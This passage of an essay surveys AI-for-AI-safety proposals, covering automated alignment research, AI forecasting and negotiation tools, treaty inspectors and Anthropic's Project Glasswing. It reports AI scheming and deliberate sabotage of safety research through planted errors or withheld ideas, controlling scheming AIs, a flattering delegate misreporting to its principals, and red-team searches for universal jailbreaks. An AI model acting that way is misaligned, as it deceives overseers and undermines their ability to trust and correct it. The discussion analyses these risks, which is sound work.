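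### Checking the work of AI researchers

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for AI safety. The main technical objections also apply most strongly to it. The first objection is that people can't get good safety research out of AI if they can't tell good research from bad. An AI might appeal to its evaluators' biases, cheat on the tests, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

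*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith's next essay, replies by dividing research according to how people check it. Work that aims to improve a number is the easiest to judge. Ordinary science is harder, but people can rely on experiments and mathematical proofs. In conceptual research, such as arguing that a safety plan will work on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, people can only think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement is poor. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the research that people can test, and would then use that research to find better ways of supervising the rest. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory unaided, can reproduce the results with the AI's help.

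Some evidence now supports the optimistic half of this argument. In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers on ten kinds of alignment failure. On deception, the agents' methods improved safety scores without reducing the model's capabilities. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. A benchmark can score each attempt at these tasks, so they are the kind on which Carlsmith expected AI to do well.

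Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that success on such tasks may not be enough. Before the next generation of AI is used, someone has to estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it pursues power of its own while appearing to cooperate. Nobody can measure this directly in a sufficiently advanced AI, so the estimate depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Even AIs doing the research without trying to deceive anyone would make errors that people missed, and they might combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

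Suppose three tests each miss a tenth of all scheming AIs. If they fail independently, only one scheming AI in a thousand will get past all three. But if they depend on the same mistaken assumption, all three could miss the same tenth. An estimate that assumed independence would then be too low by a factor of a hundred, even though each test's individual result was correct.

Carlsmith agrees that any case for an AI's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for an AI about as good at alignment research as the best human experts, without a major conceptual breakthrough. His optimism depends most on the step Bowkis and colleagues identified, which is combining the evidence, and better scores on individual benchmarks do little to show whether people can do it.

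The difficulty also affects the race between the two loops. A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate because companies can measure its success in revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on fallible judgement and may allow only one serious mistake. Carlsmith makes a similar point about failed training runs and failed safety cases, and he considers the extra time gained through restraint extremely valuable. If the commenter is right, AI labour will expand the safety range faster, but still more slowly than the frontier advances, so developers will also need restraint.

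### Sabotage and dangerous helpers

Sabotage would make evaluation much harder. A scheming AI has a reason to do capabilities research well and safety research badly, since good safety research might expose it. It could plant errors designed to escape notice for a long time, or deliberately withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways to get safe research anyway:

- The first AI systems able to do the work might not be schemers. He thought it quite unlikely in 2025 that existing models were scheming, and a system that does short, limited tasks may not need long-term goals at all.
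- Researchers might detect scheming and prevent it, with help from weaker AI.
- Developers might get useful work even from a scheming AI, if they could check its output rigorously and close off its chances to escape or manipulate people.

He says that the last option should scare us, and that anyone in that position should first look for another plan, such as restraint. He wants developers to use it, if at all, only until they learn how to rule out scheming in later systems.

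A further objection is that any AI able to help much would also be able to take over. Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues (2024), who say the strategy has an "ordering error" because people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI to solve it. By his account, MIRI's leaders would rather halt AI development and enhance human intelligence first, so that smarter people could work on alignment. Carlsmith replies that a system at the level of the best human researchers should be easier to make safe than a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could certainly align the weaker system and then use its help. The difficulty of aligning a superintelligence is therefore the wrong measure of how hard it is to align the weaker system, though people may be unable to do even that.

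### Markets, faster progress and cover for racing

The remaining objections are practical. Market forces might make Forethought's efforts pointless, since investors would have built the tools anyway or the next general model might do the same job better. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that most gains won't last, but reply that markets may take a year or two to adjust and that a short advantage can matter if it comes at a critical time. They also advise choosing tools that the market neglects and collecting data, which stays useful longer than software built around one model.

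The podcast's host, Fin Moorhouse, pressed this point on cybersecurity, where he thought AI companies would spend billions if money could make them safer. Vaintrob replied that governments and biotechnology companies were still investing too little. Her answer is more convincing for tools that protect people who will never pay for them, and def/acc investors find such tools hard to fund. A small group worried about existential risk probably can't make much difference to a product that large companies already want.

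Others fear that building protective tools will speed up AI as a whole. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this effect is very small for something like a negotiation tool. For automated research, which could easily spread to other fields, they say people should weigh the harm of faster progress against the benefit. Carlsmith adds that companies already spend so much on advancing AI that safety researchers can speed it up only a little. This is reasonable while the safety field is small. But all three hope that leading companies will eventually devote a large share of their computing power to this work, and methods for automating alignment research at that scale would be useful for capabilities research too.

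Carlsmith also admits that companies could use AI for AI safety as cover for racing ahead. A company can always say that it needs a stronger model for its safety research. He replies that people should judge whether an idea is right separately from how others might misuse it. If AI for AI safety is a good path, he thinks they should say so and find other ways to limit the misuse, but he doesn't say what those ways are. One useful check would be to measure how much of a company's AI labour goes to safety, since he also lists inadequate investment among his main worries. He answers the complaint that the idea distracts people from restraint by saying that it deserves a substantial share of their effort, but he doesn't propose a split.

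### The six questions

| Question | Forethought's AI tools | Carlsmith's AI for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Researchers, start-ups and existing institutions, with help from whoever controls computing power | Many people and AI systems, with AI developers doing much of the safety research; he doesn't say who would use force |
| What must the AI be able to do? | Anything from checking facts to automating safety research, depending on the tool | Improve safety radically, ideally before it could disempower humanity |
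| What does the plan do to other developers? | Mostly leaves them alone, but may monitor and bind those that sign a treaty | Gives them better safety methods, protects the world from their AI, and may shut down dangerous projects |
| Do they consent? | Those that sign a treaty do; most of the tools don't require it | To agreements, yes; to cyberattacks or military enforcement, no |
| Does it work if one stays out? | Only if the tools protect people from what it builds | Only if defences can contain its AI or somebody can stop it |
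| What counts as success? | Better odds of getting through the dangers ahead, with no stated level of risk | Developers build only what they can make safe, or they don't build superintelligence |

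## AI tools for coordination and sensemaking

Two groups of tools on Forethought's list are meant to improve people's decisions. *Sensemaking tools* help people find out what is true and what may happen, and *coordination tools* help parties reach, verify or enforce agreements. Forethought hopes such tools would let rival AI developers slow down together when none dares to do it alone.

In a simple model, two leading developers, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to pause their next big training run for six months. Each scores the outcome at 8 if both pause, 4 if both race, 7 if it races alone and 0 if it pauses alone. Both prefer a joint pause, but they may still race. If Alder thinks Birch will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 8q to Alder and racing is worth 7q + 4(1 − q). Pausing is better only if q is above 80%, and a company that can't monitor its rival's data centres will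 rarely be that sure.

### Forecasting what a pause would do

Alder's scores depend on a forecast that racing is dangerous. If Birch thinks the danger is slight, it will value racing alone much more highly, and no agreement will hold. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with a strong record could bring the two sides' expectations closer together, if both sides trust the forecasters.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes how an AI forecaster would work. A user might ask in ordinary words how dangerous next year's models will be. The system turns this into several precise questions whose answers people can check later. For each one, it looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent information and estimates a probability. It then explains the results, including how the precise questions differ from what the user had in mind.

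The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with expert humans on questions that people can score. ForecastBench is a public test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of prediction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

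The human forecasts in this comparison are extrapolated from superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in 2024, a method it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

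Another weakness, identified in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on market questions, so anyone who copies it will do respectably. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either. On these questions, parity between people and machines may mean only that both stay close to the market price.

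A live contest avoids the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that luck could easily produce (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is

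100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave 50% to something that happened, a gap of 0.26 points means the bots gave it 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20.03 points, which is like giving the same event 41%. The best professionals may still be ahead, since four of the ten beat every individual bot.

Alder and Birch need answers to harder questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists three kinds on which AI forecasters are weak or untested:

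- *Conditional questions* ask what will happen if something else does, such as a joint pause. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.
- *Causal questions* ask what difference the pause itself would make. Developers might pause mainly after something has alarmed them. A forecaster could then correctly predict more accidents in years with pauses, even if pausing prevented some. The institute is studying such questions in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.
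- *AI progress* has repeatedly outrun the forecasts of the best people and machines. Alexander's example of an underestimate is their forecast, from the summer of 2026, that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

A good record of forecasting elections and share prices is therefore limited evidence that forecasts about a pause will be accurate. Forethought similarly argues that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions, and that current models often don't detect when a question is unfamiliar. If Alder and Birch trusted such a forecast too much, they could agree with each other and both be wrong.

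### Checking public claims

AI fact-checking has spread furthest on X, through Community Notes, the system of user-approved corrections that Buterin admired. At first users wrote all the notes, and an algorithm chose which to display based on users' ratings. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI systems should write notes too, but only people should rate them. X admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025.

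Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. On a scale from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher. Li and Bakker give each rater a position f, negative on the left and positive on the right, and their main model puts the AI's advantage at

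0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

AI notes did better on average than notes by people with raters on the left, centre and right, but the model implies that strongly right-leaning raters prefer notes by people. The advantage of AI notes falls to zero at about −1.0 on the left and at 0.55 on the right.

X nevertheless displayed only 13.07% of the AI's notes, against 18.02% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so when both kinds of writer covered a post, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI's notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher for helpfulness, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the share that would have qualified for display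 did not differ significantly.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a single AI writer, run by X's own Community Notes team, was producing 52% of the notes that X displayed broadly while using only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. X sets each AI writer's daily limit by the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer that scores 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may publish 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on this measure.

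Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs Community Notes, and they measure success by raters' approval. Their AI note writer includes a model with extra training on Community Notes data and discards drafts that raters are unlikely to approve. Because a note can win approval from people who usually disagree and still be wrong, the figures are good evidence that people accept AI fact-checks but weaker evidence that the checks are accurate.

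A 2024 experiment mentioned in Vaintrob's podcast interview found that long conversations with an AI assistant weakened some conspiracy beliefs. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes attaching notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet, and Vaintrob imagines AI systems that grade pundits' past statements and publish each pundit's record.

These tools work best where somebody has already established the facts. In Li and Bakker's experiment, the AI did well on posts about health and conspiracy theories but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. If a rumour spread that Birch had secretly started its training run, no published source could settle it, because the evidence would be inside Birch's data centre.

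### Delegates that search for a deal

Before Alder and Birch can check an agreement, they have to settle how much computing each may use, which safety research is exempt, how long the pause lasts, how often inspections happen, what inspections cost and what the penalty is. With five options for each of these six terms, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible packages. Human negotiators will discuss only a handful, because each new proposal takes research and meetings.

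Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes negotiations in which each side has an AI delegate. The delegate reads its company's documents, asks the executives about anything unclear, and learns which terms they would trade for others. A neutral AI mediator receives each side's private position from its delegate, keeps it confidential, and searches for packages of terms that both sides would like. For example, Alder may care most about exempting a safety project, and Birch about keeping the location of its data centre secret. The delegates bring back a proposal and explain why it would be hard to get more, and the executives accept or refuse it.

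Privacy matters because a party that reveals how much it would concede is worse off if the talks fail. Forethought notes that, by known impossibility theorems, the mediator can't remove every incentive to lie unless the parties give up many good deals. Short of that, designers can only make lying rarely worthwhile, or make it hard for the parties to tell when it is.

The experimental evidence concerns mediators more than delegates. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) assigned people in a dispute to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or none. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human novices did. In disputes with a lot of room for mutual gain, it may also have helped people find more of it, but this result was only marginally significant. The AI also sent significantly more messages suggesting trade-offs, which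 a mediator between Alder and Birch would have to do. Because the human mediators were novices, the study doesn't show that the AI could replace an experienced diplomat.

The Habermas Machine (2024) drafted statements that people with different political views could all support. Participants in a large British study preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Habermolt* (2026). Such a system speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives to deliberate for them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) limits the AI mediator to combining views into statements for the parties to approve.

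Forethought thinks people can try automated negotiation now, starting with matters as small as an office thermostat, but it considers today's security inadequate for high-stakes negotiations. It also says nobody has solved the problem of making a delegate serve its principal's real interests instead of telling the principal what they want to hear. For example, a flattering delegate might tell Alder's executives that a weak inspection clause is a great success.

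### An inspector that forgets

Suppose the delegates have found a package, and Alder wants to know whether Birch is keeping to it. Birch would happily prove that it is, but won't show a competitor what its chips are doing. Forethought and Vaintrob both propose an AI inspector, which would work like this:

1. The companies agree on narrow questions, such as whether Birch has used more than a set amount of computing for training since the pause began.
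2. Birch opens its records to the inspector, which asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. The inspector answers the questions. It also reports how good its access was and whether it met attempts to mislead it.
4. Both companies receive the report. The operator then deletes Birch's data, or resets the inspector to its state before it saw them.

Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Rose Hadshar discussed the same idea on Forethought's podcast as automated arms inspection.

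The inspector doesn't have to be perfect. Say that Alder starts out 60% confident that Birch will comply, and that the inspector catches 90% of cheats and clears 95% of honest developers. After a clean report, Alder's confidence should be

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 93%

That is above the 80% at which pausing becomes the better choice. If the inspector catches only half of all cheats, the figure falls to 74%, and Alder should race. With these numbers, the inspector has to catch about 64% of cheats to save the agreement.

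False alarms are also a problem. If the inspector examines both companies every month for six months, it could falsely accuse an honest company in any of twelve inspections. If each inspection has a 5% error rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is 46%. The agreement therefore needs a procedure for checking an accusation before anyone restarts a training run.

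The inspector has to report accurately to Alder without retaining Birch's data, and both companies need to be able to verify this. If Alder supplies the system, Birch will suspect that it secretly sends data back to Alder, but if Birch runs it on its own machines, Alder will suspect tampering. Forethought therefore suggests research on how two parties in a room with a computer could establish exactly what code it is running.

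Birch could also give the inspector false records or leave out a data centre. One of Forethought's suggested first projects is a system that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. Forethought considers confidential inspection technically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability. It guesses that early uses will be legal and financial audits and supply chain checks, where a mistake would be much less serious than in an AI treaty.

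### When an AI enforces the terms

Forethought describes an AI arbitrator for contract disputes that enforces its own decisions, whereas an inspector can only report a breach. The parties confirm its reading of the contract in advance and put money in escrow. In a dispute, the arbitrator gathers records, interviews both sides, explains its decision and releases the money accordingly. A party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or larger fees for human auditors and, as a last resort, can go to court.

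A deposit that a company forfeits if it is caught cheating could keep the pause in place when one side is tempted to cheat. If Birch buys better chips and its score for racing alone rises from 7 to 10, it now gains 2 by cheating. If the inspector catches nine cheats out of ten, a deposit worth slightly more than 2.2 on the same scale cancels that gain. But no deposit will deter a company that expects superintelligence to make it the most powerful organisation on earth.

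Stronger penalties bring back compulsion. Forethought suggests that AI might enforce parts of a treaty, but doesn't specify which parts or what the AI might do to a violator. The AI could, for instance, switch off Birch's chips. Unlike the target of a pivotal act, Birch agreed to this penalty when it signed the treaty, but it won't agree when the AI enforces it. If no one can overrule the system, a false alarm has the same effect as a real breach.

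A third developer, Cedar, never signed. If Alder and Birch use the same system on Cedar's chips, they are doing what MIRI's careful project would have done, with two owners instead of one. Monitoring would also involve compulsion. Forethought wants AI to check that people aren't building extremely destructive weapons, and to do it without exposing their private data. This would protect privacy better than ordinary surveillance does, but people would still have no choice about being watched.

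### Whether better information stops anyone

In a passage of *AGI Ruin* quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky rejected a sensemaking tool that did not yet exist. He imagined somebody using GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He wrote that this would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory, and that even if somebody did stop Facebook, an open-source group could destroy the world a year later.

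X now has a similar system that uses Grok models instead of GPT-4. It displays many more corrections than before, but they give no AI developer a reason to stop, so Yudkowsky has been right so far on that narrow point. The company that runs the fact-checker also trains Grok, which makes it one of the developers somebody might need to stop.

Critch accepted that no weak AI could stop other AI developers in a single act, but an AI fact-checker could be one small part of his pivotal process. This reply is sound, but it relies on others to carry out the decisive parts of that process.

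Forethought's argument about competition is a better answer. Developers may race even though they would all rather be careful, because none can rely on the others to be careful. Alder and Birch already agree about the danger, so more public argument wouldn't change what they do, but a good inspector would. Yudkowsky's remark was about persuading people, so it doesn't apply to a tool that lets people who are already persuaded trust one another.

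If Cedar is four months behind, about as far as the best open models trail the leaders, it will catch up before a six-month pause ends. Alder and Birch must then bring Cedar into the agreement, shorten the pause or find someone who can compel Cedar to join. Better information may persuade a government to compel it, as Christiano hoped, but Cedar would then be stopped by the state's power rather than by the tools. The tools can reduce, perhaps greatly, the number of developers that someone has to coerce, but Yudkowsky's objection still holds for the rest.

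### Collusion, threats and lock-in

An agreement between the two leading companies to produce less also resembles a cartel. Forethought acknowledges that coordination tools could help AI companies collude against everyone else or help a small group plan a coup. Conspirators usually have to worry that one of them will talk. An AI inspector that verifies each member's loyalty and then deletes what it learned would make conspiring much safer for them.

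Tools for making binding commitments carry a different danger. If Birch can program a system to carry out a threat automatically, Birch can demand concessions that others would refuse if they thought it might be bluffing. Alder then has a reason to commit first. Forethought warns of such a race to extort others with credible threats. If two parties commit to incompatible demands, their systems may carry out both threats even though neither party wants them to.

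Commitments can also last too long, which is the premature lock-in that Forethought warned about. Alder and Birch might write a fifty-year rule based on what they know about AI this year and give a machine the power to enforce it. Terms that expire would reduce this danger but weaken the promise. Forethought suggests a tool that would examine charters and treaties and forecast how proposed rules might fail or how someone could abuse them. A faction could use the same tool to find weaknesses in a constitution it wanted to attack.

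Forethought replies that companies will build coordination tools anyway, so careful people should get involved early to influence their design. It considers transparent group facilitation and widely available charter analysis fairly safe, but leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Alder and Birch need confidentiality, but so would people organizing a cartel or a coup. A public register of every agreement that an AI inspects might help if it named the parties and the questions but kept the evidence secret.

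### Who builds and pays for the tools

Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already sell AI forecasts. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. X pays for its own note writer and lets outsiders run others. Of the 65 accounts that had begun X's qualifying process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

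Charities support projects at an earlier stage. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for twelve weeks in 2025 and offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to people building AI tools to help people coordinate and improve what they know. The foundation said the programme "could be decisive in averting existential risk", which is a high expectation for pilot projects. Forethought's later designs are meant to give such builders a specific starting point.

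The tools that Alder and Birch need most are the hardest to fund. Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration, but thinks confidential inspection will need money from governments and donors because it is expensive to develop and benefits everyone. The inspector is still only a design, though fact-checking and forecasting tools are widely used. Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than companies do.

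### The six questions

| Question | Forecasters and fact-checkers | Delegates and inspectors | AI enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Start-ups, platforms and their users | The parties to an agreement, with a neutral operator | Whoever the treaty puts in charge of the system |
| What must the AI be able to do? | Predict and check facts about as well as experts, including on unfamiliar questions | Represent a principal faithfully, detect most cheating and provably forget what it saw | Judge breaches reliably and impose a penalty that the violator can't block |
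| What does the plan do to other developers? | Informs them and their critics | Limits and inspects those that sign | Penalises violators, and could shut them down |
| Do they consent? | The tools don't require it | Yes | When they sign, but not when the penalty comes; outsiders never do |
| Does it work if one stays out? | People still learn more, but nobody has to stop | Only if the outsider is too far behind to catch up during the pause | Only if the system can also reach the outsider |
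| What counts as success? | People foresee dangers and agree on more of the facts | Developers that want to slow down can trust one another to do it | Breaking the agreement doesn't pay |

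## Giving defenders the strongest AI first: Project Glasswing and resilience funding

Unlike the AI inspector, AI that protects software has been used on a large scale since spring 2026. That April, Anthropic did not release its newest model to the public because the model was exceptionally good at hacking. Instead, the company gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their programs before other AI developers had a similar model. This programme, Project Glasswing, is a practical test of Buterin's hope that AI can help defenders as fast as it helps attackers.

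### From restricted access to general release

Some mistakes in software, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker crash a machine, take it over or steal data. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the vulnerability, write a patch and get people to install it.

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write and reason about code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also sees hacking ability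 as a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any developer that makes its models better at programming will also make them better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

Glasswing began on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, as announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic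 expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and called its safeguards robust enough. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that only a handful of organisations could safely have such a model. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards throughout, so the statement about safeguards may have been out of date when it appeared. Its announcements don't explain what changed in that week.

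Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that they did so in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the classifiers for almost any request, and found none. AISI made some progress towards finding one in a brief test. Glasswing's partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the restrictions on hacking.

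### Finding was faster than fixing

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for a few individual partners, but no total for how many of these vulnerabilities the partners had fixed. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

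The record for open-source software is more complete. Anthropic scans the code with its models, and six outside security firms try to reproduce what the models find. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November. Anthropic then reports findings to each project's maintainers, some of whom also ask for unchecked ones. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones in November.

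| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 vulnerabilities a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual backlog is somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. However, users remain vulnerable until they install the patches.

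Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code are much quicker. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This suggests the main shortage is of people with the time and authority to approve changes. Anthropic's help did little to address that shortage at first, because it offered 25 times as much in credits as in donations, and credits can't pay a volunteer to review a patch. In August it announced another $35 million for open-source security, aimed more directly at patching but again in credits.

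Critics also questioned the figures. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a June post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, said that almost none of the flaws had patches and that something about the data seemed "fishy". Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger. The dashboard showed 421 patched vulnerabilities, but the ledger showed only 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 other findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check his comparison.

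Garrity doubts that nearly all the findings are valid. Part of the disagreement comes from Anthropic's definition, which counts a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Nearly all the findings could therefore count as valid even if many of the reports improve nothing.

The model also overrates severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In Anthropic's figures from May, reviewers agreed with only 62.4% of the high or critical ratings they checked. Counts of serious flaws based on the model's ratings are therefore probably much too high.

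### How far ahead the model was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) collected the public evidence and treated finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into one index. Epoch estimated that the version of Mythos given to Glasswing's partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

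The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Twenty-one major organisations recorded 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. But the project also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The code library curl is a useful test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools.

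If Epoch is right, withholding Mythos denied attackers a rare skill, exploitation, while giving defenders a smaller improvement in a skill they could largely buy already. Defenders still gained something from Mythos's skill at exploitation, because a model that can write a working exploit can show that a flaw is real. This reduces the time wasted on false alarms, which helped because maintainers lacked time more than anything else.

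### How soon others caught up

On 30 April, 23 days after the launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos had completed it in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

That comparison used an early version of Mythos. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second simulation. Both simulations used small, undefended networks that the attacker had already entered, so the results don't show how the models would do against an alert security team. Epoch estimated that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of trend, which implies that Mythos was ahead of GPT-5.5 by another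 four or five months of normal progress.

On 13 June, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the first serious open-weight competitor. AISI found that on narrow hacking tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos in targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities. Both results can be true if matching Mythos at finding flaws is easier than matching its full range of hacking skills. Three weeks before the release, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

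On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. By October, Zhipu had followed GLM-5.2 with GLM 5.3. GLM 5.3 used Firefox's fixes to create attacks, so defenders can't count on keeping a flaw secret until everyone has installed the patch.

### Attacks and outages in late 2026

If models like Mythos mainly helped attackers, the second half of 2026 should have brought many more successful attacks. The clearest change so far is in the number of known flaws. The number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). The weekly count had peaked at 5,461 in mid-October (Ward, 2026, *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it*). A VulnCheck researcher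 credits AI with most of the increase, though the records don't show whether AI found a given flaw.

Attackers don't appear to be exploiting twice as many flaws, and the number that need urgent patching, because attackers already use them or probably will, hasn't grown much. But attackers have become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found that when attackers used publicly available exploit code, 88% of the exploitation happened within 48 hours of its release. An organisation that installs patches once a month would usually be in time if attackers took 80 days, but far too late if they took 48 hours.

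Faster patching can also cause outages. During six days in November, Microsoft 365 went down, the US aviation authority grounded all flights, customers of large banks couldn't reach their money, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth argued that AI is forcing organisations to install fixes so quickly that the fixes break other things. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relayed a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, also blamed a growing number of AI attackers.

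The official explanations only partly support this. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in a July update, and the transport secretary blamed a contractor who was replacing copper wiring. No company or agency has called any of the outages an attack. Rushed repairs could plausibly have caused some of them, but the evidence linking those repairs to flaws that AI found is weak.

### Who chooses the defenders

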